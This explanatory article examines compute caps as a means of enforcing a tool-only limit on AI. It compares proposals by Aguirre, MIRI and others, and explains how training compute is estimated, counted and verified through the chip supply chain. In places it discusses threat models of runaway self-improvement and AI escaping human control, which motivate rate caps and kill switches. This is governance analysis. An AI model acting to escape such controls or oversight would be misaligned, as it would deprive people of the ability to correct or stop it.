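# Compute caps as the means of enforcing a tool-only limit on AI

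## What a compute cap is and why a tool-only regime wants one

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used for artificial intelligence. "Compute" refers both to the calculations that make or run an AI system and to the chips that perform them. A cap can apply to the total compute a developer uses to produce a model, the speed at which a finished system runs, or the number of chips an operator may link together without supervision. A cap prohibits anything above the limit, whereas the compute thresholds already in law let developers continue if they meet extra requirements. The European Union's AI Act sets such requirements for models above a certain amount of training compute, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

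Some proposals for AI policy would allow AI tools but ban AI that could replace people across the whole range of their work, and would use compute caps to enforce the ban. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues for such a regime at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

### Training, post-training and inference

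A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input into an output. A training program sets the weights automatically. It gives the network an example, scores the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The score, called the loss, measures how far off the predictions are. Developers call this stage pretraining.

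Post-training comes next. Its main method today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the one that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Developers can also use it to train a model to use software tools or carry out long tasks with many steps. "Training compute" means all the computation, across both stages, that went into the finished weights.

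Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. It continues for as long as anyone uses the model, whereas training happens once per model. Aguirre points out that training amounts to a long series of inferences with small changes to the weights in between. The same chips can often do both, so a data centre built to serve customers may also be able to train a model.

### Totals and rates

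A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large models take so many that people write the total as a power of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a computer performs these operations. A good deal of confusion about compute limits comes from mixing up the total with the speed.

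The usual yardstick for hardware is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. (Speeds can vary by a factor of ten or so with the precision of the numbers and the design of the chip, so a figure in FLOP/s means little unless the precision comes with it.) Suppose a developer has 1,000 of them and runs them at full speed:

1,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^18 FLOP/s

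10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^18 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% of full speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the same job takes about 290 days.

A developer can reach the same total compute at very different rates. Ten thousand H100s at full speed perform 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days, while a hundred need more than three years. A rule about totals and a rule about rates therefore restrict different things, but limiting the number of linked chips also limits, in practice, how large a total anyone can reach before the project takes too long to be worthwhile.

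Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Aguirre estimates, very roughly, that a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person does, which one to ten H100s can supply. In theory, the thousand chips that spent months training the model could then run between a hundred and a thousand copies of it at human speed.

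### Why more training compute has meant more capable models

Extra compute lets a developer train a larger network, which can store more patterns, on more data. Doubling both the number of weights and the amount of text needs about four times the FLOP. As compute increases, the loss falls regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for this reason. A developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

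Loss only measures prediction, and a better predictor of text is not obviously better at chemistry or programming. Aguirre argues that the two go together because the training text contains the products of many tasks, and a network must in effect learn to perform those tasks to predict the text well. Compute predicts loss more reliably than it predicts any one ability. He considers it almost certain that larger models with more training compute will have new and better abilities, but hard to say beforehand which ones.

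Some evidence for the general link comes from Epoch AI's method for filling gaps in its records. When a developer has published too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch's researchers infer it from the model's scores on standard tests. They checked the method on models whose true compute they knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small given that the models' compute differed by a factor of fifty or more, and the method could not work unless scores followed compute fairly closely. However, the researchers calibrated it only on models of similar efficiency and did not apply it to "reasoning" models, which use additional compute at inference before they answer.

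Developers have acted on the pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The growth has come from more chips working in parallel, longer runs and better chips. The largest training run on record is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table lists several of Epoch AI's compute figures and how long 1,000 H100s running at full speed would take to reach each one.

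| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | almost 5 years |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | almost 15 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | almost 16 years |

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. At full speed, it could do all the computation used to train Grok 4 in about four days.

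These figures are uncertain. Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and Grok 4 is only the largest run that outsiders know of. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate. The companies know the numbers but mostly keep them private.

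A partial exception came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The company clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, the figure implies that some very strong models of 2026 took less than a quarter of the training compute that Grok-3 took in early 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had earlier reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some observers suspected xAI had worse training methods than its rivals. Compute strongly influences capability,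 but it is a poor way to rank models from different years or companies.

### What a tool-only regime forbids

Aguirre uses the letters of AGI, normally short for "artificial general intelligence", as the initials of three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks, and intelligence is competence at cognitive work. The regime allows a system to have one or two of these to a high degree but forbids the combination of all three at high levels. A chess program, for example, plays far better than any person but can do nothing else, and a chatbot may cover almost every subject but still wait for its user after each answer. Aguirre argues that the combination of all three makes people so effective, and that a machine that had it could replace them wholesale.

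The systems that remain are Tool AI. They stay under human direction because they do not have all three properties to a high degree, or because their makers can guarantee limits on what they do. In everyday usage, a tool passively supplies information for a person to act on, while an agent takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal. Aguirre treats this difference as a spectrum and would allow competent agents as tools if they are narrow and controllable. He does not intend the ban to be permanent, because he thinks humanity might later choose to build more independent systems once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

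### Why the limit falls on computation

To write that definition into law and ban any system that is high in all three respects, a legislature would first have to decide what "high" means. People's abilities vary too much to provide a single human level to measure against, and an AI system can far surpass people at one task while failing at a closely related one. Autonomy comes in degrees, with no natural threshold. Companies would contest every term because a great deal of money would depend on the answer. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI, for their contract, as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue. That definition is measurable but has little to do with whether a system is safe.

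Better definitions would not solve the problem of timing, because the properties that the law regulates appear only once a model exists. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, and it acquired many abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen. Nobody can yet reliably identify such abilities by examining the weights, so someone has to run the model and test it. Autonomy can come even later, because developers turn a model into an agent partly by connecting it to tools, such as web search or the ability to execute programs, and partly by "scaffolding", ordinary software that passes a model's outputs back to it, or to another copy, as new inputs. The same weights can therefore run a chat assistant in one product and an agent in another, and an inspector who saw only the chat assistant would miss the agent.

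By then the developer has the model. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a regulator who steps in at this stage must make a company write off that money. The regulator must also make sure that no copy of the weights, which are just a large file, exists elsewhere.

Computation is easier to regulate on both counts. It is a quantity, so a law can state the limit as a number, and a developer has to settle the rough size of a training run before it starts, because the run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months. A regulator can therefore refuse permission before there is a model to steal, copy or write off. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments can track the chips from the manufacturers onward.

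A cap is convenient, but it regulates an input to training, not the forbidden properties themselves. If compute correlates closely with those properties, a cap will stop most of the systems that the regime is meant to stop and few others. Otherwise, it will ban harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. The evidence from scaling mainly links training compute to intelligence and, to some extent, generality. No comparable curve links it to autonomy.

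A limit could also be based on measurements other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies pace themselves by common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. By definition, pretraining loss does not measure anything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards, while a count of total training compute at least includes the compute used at that stage.

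Aguirre wants hard caps on both training and operation, set in law and built into the chips, alongside stricter liability and safety standards that rise with the risk. Other proposals put more weight on limiting the hardware that people may assemble. There are three kinds of limit. A training cap limits the total FLOP used to produce a model, to keep anyone from making a system capable enough to be dangerous. A rate cap limits the FLOP/s at which a system may run, so that even a capable model cannot work much faster than the people who supervise it. A cluster limit restricts how many chips an operator may link together without registration and monitoring, to prevent anyone from secretly carrying out a forbidden training run.

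## The proposals and the limits they set

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed a growing number of international agreements on AI, several of which set numerical limits on the computation a developer may use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold.

An early example is a draft treaty for a global compute cap by Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, a policy researcher. States that joined would ban making, owning or using any AI system, military or civilian, that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Developers could build systems that took between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP after showing that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments, outside audits and information security.

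Miotti and Wasil wrote the treaty in 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the treaty allows, so the treaty, read literally, would have taken GPT-4 out of use. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all fields), however little compute they need. Miotti and Wasil expected the compute limit to go out of date as methods improved, so states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

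Most later plans also set two compute thresholds, with a ban above the higher one and lighter duties above the lower one. The thresholds differ widely between plans.

### Where each plan draws its lines

Aguirre would ban training a system with more than 10^27 FLOP or running one faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. Companies would have to report their compute to a regulator once it reached 10^25 FLOP for training or 10^18 FLOP/s for running. At first they could send good-faith quarterly estimates, but they would later need stronger proof.

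*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and several co-authors, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries set up stable institutions to oversee AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and list this plan's limits as 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for speed, with licences required from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. The plan allows as much training compute as Aguirre does but only a tenth of the speed. It also prohibits some AI systems based on what they do, such as improving other AI systems. Aguirre endorses the plan. He describes it as more centralised than his own, because all frontier development would go through a single international body, and he thinks it would take more political will.

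Miotti helped write both the 10^24 treaty and the 10^27 plan, so the difference between low and high caps is not simply a disagreement between two groups.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their buyers that would let governments halt training runs above a threshold. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling.

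The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in the earlier treaty, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP and that limit. It would also prohibit post-training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, restrict some AI research, and require operators to move any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, into a monitored facility. People could keep using models made before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

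| Plan | Training ban above | Speed ban above | Duties on training from | Duties on hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10^24 FLOP | none | 10^21 FLOP | large concentrations, no figure |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | – | 10^25 FLOP (example) | 10^20 FLOP/s (example) |
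| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | none | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

Koopmanschap and Barten publish a similar table. Their figures for Aguirre and MIRI match the originals, but two of their labels need correcting. They list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for Al Ramiah and colleagues, with anything above it prohibited. The original gives 10^25 as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the table may reflect what the group had in mind. The table also labels Aguirre's lower tier as licensing, but for training runs that tier only requires registration and reporting. The label fits his hardware rule better, since a fast enough cluster would need regular permission to keep computing. The table leaves out the Miotti and Wasil treaty.

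The thousandfold difference between a training ban at 10^24 FLOP and one at 10^27 is large in practice. A thousand H100s at full speed would reach the lower limit in under twelve days and the higher one in almost 32 years. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, which a start-up or a university could raise. Only the largest AI companies could pay for a 10^27 run.

### Aguirre's cap as a backstop

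When Aguirre published his plan in March 2025, its cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than anyone had used to train a model. As far as outsiders know, no model has reached it since, and Grok 4 took only about half that much. The cap therefore leaves every known model legal, but Colossus 2 could now reach it in about eight days at full speed.

Aguirre set the cap this high because he wants it to prevent a runaway, in which AI systems design better AI systems until the result is far beyond human control. He thinks hard limits on training and speed can probably stop this, but he does not expect them to stop AGI. He calls the cap a backstop and writes that a cap is unlikely to block an AGI strong enough to disrupt society unless it is set quite low, because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk.

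He notes that the figure of 10^27 exceeds the compute used to train any model so far, and that a larger or smaller number might prove justified as people learn how capability scales with compute. He does not derive the figure from any estimate of what superintelligence would need.

For AGI itself, Aguirre relies first on liability. A company that built or ran a system high in autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm the system did even if the company had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to settle among themselves how much each should pay. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Aguirre hopes this liability will lead companies not to build AGI until they can make it controllable,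 and he wants courts to be able to order a halt if they go ahead anyway.

A company could return to ordinary liability, where a victim generally has to show fault, by claiming one of the safe harbours in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. These cover systems that are weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. To claim any of these, the developer would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system qualifies, to an agency or an accredited auditor. Another safe harbour, for low compute, is much easier to claim because the developer only has to supply credible estimates of training compute and maximum running speed.

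The compute threshold for that safe harbour would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. This now looks too generous, because Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were set at its upper limit, and Aguirre's way of counting gave similar totals, the company could avoid strict liability for some very capable models without showing that they were weak, narrow or passive. A legislature would probably have to choose a lower number, which his wording allows.

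Regulation would come later, since Aguirre expects it to take more time than a change in liability law. He proposes five risk tiers:

- A system strong in none of the three properties faces no requirements.
- A system strong in one of them needs no permission for training, though some uses may need an approved safety case.
- A system strong in two needs registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release.
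- A system strong in all three needs approval of its safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and build in a kill switch that nobody can remove.
- Any model above either compute cap is prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap.

AGI below the compute cap is therefore legal in principle if its developer can give the guarantee, though Aguirre expects that nobody could do so soon. The cap sets a higher limit than the line between tools and AGI, so that line depends mainly on liability and on the tier for systems strong in all three properties.

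This raises the problem of definition again, because somebody has to decide what counts as "strong". Aguirre classes GPT-4 as strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence, and a self-driving car as strong in autonomy but not in generality. Autonomy is strong if a system carries out many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. The last condition accounts for scaffolding, but it makes the test depend on what "easily" means.

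### MIRI's cap and the gamble behind it

MIRI sets its limit below the frontier. According to Scher and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier in 2025, and MIRI's example agreement would have prohibited training either as a new model. MIRI explains why it set the limit so low in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

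MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. A compute limit that is too low would give up a great deal of value. But nobody knows how high the limit could be before it risked disaster, because it is not known how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a system that could do AI research by itself.

MIRI sees two obstacles to using scaling laws to set the cap. A forecaster would have to connect loss to a real-world ability, perhaps through test scores, and then show that the tests reflect real work. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible after a halt, if the halt did stop progress on methods, but that would be too late for anyone who has to set the cap beforehand.

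Some signs also suggested that the danger might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and according to anecdotal reports, AI was significantly speeding up AI development inside the companies. MIRI nevertheless believed that the frontier models of the time were not dangerous in the sense that mattered for the agreement. It compared the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

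MIRI admits that the chosen limits still involve a bet that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. A
second bet concerns runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor. If researchers break the rules and develop better methods in secret, those methods must not be good enough to produce a superintelligence with so little compute. Large hidden clusters would be a danger even if both bets were sound.

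Several practical considerations also affected the numbers:

- MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and methods would improve in the meantime. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. At threefold, a 10^24 run two years later would match one of 9 × 10^24 today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B took. This is a reason for a lower limit.
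- Large runs are easier to notice. A 10^26 run on 100,000 chips stands out far more than a 10^24 run on 1,000. This is a reason for a higher limit, but MIRI gave it little weight.
- The rules should not catch people by accident. MIRI thinks 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would never cross it unknowingly.

The argument from uncertainty is a strong reason to stay below the frontier, but it does not justify 10^24 in particular. The same argument could support a cap of 10^23, which would be safer but would sacrifice more benefits, and MIRI offers no calculation for choosing between them. It describes the thresholds as its best guess and says it is not tied to them.

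Aguirre makes the same kind of bet with a cap a thousand times higher. He is betting that 10^27 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence. His plan relies on lowering the cap if methods improve, whereas MIRI's also tries to stop them from improving. If he is wrong, his liability rules and risk tiers might still catch the system, since they apply below the cap. MIRI trusts such rules much less. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so a licensing office would have no sound basis for approving it. This disagreement about whether a regulator could tell a safe system from a dangerous one explains much of the thousandfold difference between the caps.

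### Tool-only regimes and halts

Only Aguirre's plan aims for a tool-only world in the sense that new AI could advance as long as it stayed a tool. A company could build ever better systems for medicine or engineering, and train them with twice the compute of Grok 4, if the systems lacked at least one of the three properties or came with guarantees.

MIRI proposes a halt under an agreement that does not distinguish between tools and agents. A company could keep running an existing model as an autonomous agent and improve it with up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training. It could not train a new chatbot with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, however passive, without one of the exemptions for specialised uses. MIRI's aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it would hold AI below the frontier as a precaution because it does not know how much further AI could safely advance. Other people might support such a halt because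 they worry about jobs and want AI to stay roughly where it is.

The date of a halt matters because people could keep any model that existed when the agreement took effect. MIRI judged existing models safe enough to keep, but it made that judgment before the models of 2026. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research. If a company builds such a system before the agreement takes effect, an agreement that leaves existing models in use would allow that one too.

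The other plans fall between these two. *A Narrow Path* mainly proposes a long prohibition on superintelligence. It allows licensed systems below the cap and anticipates powerful AI under human control once the science exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a temporary stop and focus on how to impose it. The Miotti and Wasil treaty would ban human-level AI and leave smaller systems available, but it is harsher on existing models than MIRI's agreement because it forbids using any model above its limit.

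### How the limits would start and change

Aguirre's appendixes include an example of how his caps could come into force, in four steps.

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The government also urges other countries that host AI development to do the same, and warns them that it may lift the American pause if they refuse.
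2. Within about a year, US rules require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers have to build in controls, so that a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", and whoever runs the hardware reports its total computation.
3. The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones, and use export controls to limit what non-members can buy.
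4. The chips report directly to the new agency. It agrees compute limits with the member states, and these become law in each of them. The agency can lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if that becomes safe. Aguirre suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising them.

The first step would have disrupted little in 2025, since no company had trained a model that large. It would disrupt more now that the biggest data centre could train one in about a week. The sequence gives the United States some leverage at the start, because so many companies depend on its market or its chips, but every step from the third on depends on China agreeing.

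MIRI also imagines a gradual start. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain attacks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits. Under the full agreement, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body would test new models and update the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change key thresholds for up to thirty days. Keeping a change longer would require approval from a council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. The council would act by unanimous consent, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

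If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a limit that governments revise only at an annual meeting, as in the Miotti and Wasil treaty, becomes three times looser in effect between meetings. MIRI's agreement has a full review conference only every three years, by which time the limit would be 27 times looser at the same rate, so it needs the technical body to act between conferences. But either government can use the veto that reassures it to block a tighter limit.

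Someone also has to work out the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and use broad tests of capability. They reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause, because a test can only cover dangers that someone has thought of, but they think tests can show how far methods have improved. If the first model to reach a certain score took 10^25 FLOP and a later one took 5 × 10^24, the panel could halve the threshold.

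The method lags because the panel learns that a smaller run is enough only after somebody has done one. The tests are also imprecise. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want a substantial safety margin below the figure the tests suggest, but they leave the size of the margin and the choice of tests to further research.

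## Why compute can be checked, and how it is counted

All of these plans need a regulator to find out how much compute a developer is using, preferably before the training run ends. Their supporters choose compute, despite its faults, because it is easier to check than any other input to an AI system.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out the argument for compute thresholds that MIRI adopts. Training compute roughly tracks a model's capability. It also tracks cost. Training with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in computing, so a limit at or above that level affects only well-funded organisations. A developer can estimate the total compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model.

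The estimate of a training run's compute improves as the run gets closer. Three to twelve months ahead, when a company plans its data centre, it knows the maximum compute it could have. One to three months ahead, it has a rough size for the model and the dataset. Small experiments then firm up the figure, and in the last two weeks or so the company settles the design and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues think the company should notify the regulator at that point, because the figure is reliable and most of the compute has not yet been used. That would suit a law that only requires notice. A regulator enforcing a cap would have only a few days to object, and would probably want the earlier, rougher figures too.

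This timetable assumes that a training run has a beginning and an end. Some developers may move to continuous training, where they update a model indefinitely, and a regulator would then have to keep a running total of compute for each model.

Much of the outside evidence comes from companies that rent out chips, which already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use sets an upper bound on the size of any single training run. If a customer rented 3 × 10^25 FLOP from one company in a year, it cannot have trained a 10^26 FLOP model on those machines. It could still have split the run between several cloud companies, and the check is weaker if the developer owns the data centre.

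A total also does not show what the chips were doing. Erben and colleagues suggest looking at how a customer has arranged them, because tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a fast network for weeks are evidence of a large training run. Regulators could also roughly estimate compute from electricity use. Comparing several figures from the same developer would expose mistakes and careless lies, but a developer could falsify all of them consistently. Ruling that out would require an inspector with access to the hardware.

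### The chip supply chain

Governments can also control compute through the few companies that make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the main bottlenecks. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the ones that do the arithmetic. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a logic chip to its memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies numbers fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.

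Because there are so few factories to watch, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Building a secret factory to avoid these controls is not realistic at present, because a plant that makes frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide.

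The argument is strongest for new, specialised chips. It doesn't cover the millions of AI chips already in use, and finding hidden ones is a separate, harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. They also expect secret factories to become more feasible if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, since simpler chips would then be enough. Some newer AI chips keep their working memory on the processor itself, so the three memory makers are not a bottleneck for those designs.

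### The other things a law could limit

Aguirre contrasts hardware with software, which costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can change in an instant. Most alternatives to compute are hard to check for the same reasons.

A regulator could easily count training tokens instead of compute, but a trillion tokens of idle chat are worth much less to a developer than a trillion tokens of textbooks. For this reason, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls data a far less reliable proxy than compute. The quality of data matters more than its volume, and there is no agreed unit for quality.

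Algorithms are harder still to control. A better training method may fit into a short paper or a conversation, and nobody can take it back once it is out. MIRI does want to restrict algorithms, but its plan could do so only because inspectors would already be monitoring the chips. They would check a training run against a list of methods that existed before the agreement and flag anything newer.

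Skilled researchers are scarce, like chips, but a government cannot measure what they know or think about. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which include monitoring where AI researchers work to discover hidden projects. MIRI notes that restrictions on research would become harder to verify if AI systems that can do research became common.

Trained weights are the most direct target, but a limit on them would come too late, because the model would already exist.

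The closest alternative to a compute limit is a limit on training cost, since a large training run needs a lot of both compute and money. Erben and colleagues think a cost limit could work but see little advantage in it. Computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed dollar limit would allow more FLOP every year. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments. A limit in FLOP avoids the first problem but only part of the second.

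### Two ways to count

A developer can work out training compute from the design of the model or from the use of the chips. For a language model, the estimate from the design is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For this purpose, the parameters are the weights. When a model processes a token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP per weight. The total is about 6 FLOP per weight per token.

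Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others around it, which takes more compute as texts get longer. Meta used very long texts for about 5% of the training. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation that includes attention and text length gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% more than the formula gives.

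The estimate from hardware is:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 H100s. Suppose that they ran for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

16,384 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6 s) ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees well with the other method, but it depends heavily on the utilisation. Language models usually train at between 20% and 60% utilisation, which over the same 70 days would give 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP respectively. An inspector therefore needs the logs to establish the actual utilisation. A worked example in the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, puts 370,000 hours on H100s at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about half.

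The design-based formula can be used before training and can separate one stage of training from another, but it requires a developer to reveal the size of the model and the dataset, which many companies keep secret. The hardware figure reveals less and includes all the work done on the chips, even if the training method is new. Because it combines all that work, it cannot easily show how much belonged to any one technique. It also misses work done on somebody else's chips, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model.

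Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) accept either method in their annex on estimating training compute, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a briefing by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

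### Aguirre's accounting

Both formulas give the compute of a run, but they don't specify which runs and other computations count toward a given model's total. Aguirre determines this with what he calls a compute causal graph.

The definition in Keep the Future Human's appendixes starts from an output, such as a chatbot's answer, and builds a graph of every digital computation that could have changed the output if its own result had been different. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. The graph extends back from the computation that produced the answer to the model's training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of that data, the graph continues into that model's training. It stops wherever a person made a significant change to the input.

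Aguirre defines "Training Compute" as all the compute in the graph of a finished model. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of examples) counts because it changes the model's weights and therefore its answers. Generating synthetic data (data produced by an AI model) counts for the same reason, as does training the model that produced it. If a developer trains several versions of a model and people choose which one to keep, the rejected versions do not count.

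The definition makes the biggest difference for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. If a law counted only the student's training, a company could train a large model in private, distil it, and sell a product that appeared to have taken very little compute.

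Suppose a company trains a student model with 8 billion weights to match the predictions of a teacher model, Llama 3.1 405B, on 2 trillion tokens of text. Training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The teacher's weights aren't updated, so running it takes 2 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6, for a total of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's original training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

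| What counts | Total for the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| The same, plus the teacher's predictions | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus the teacher's original training | 4.0 × 10^25 |

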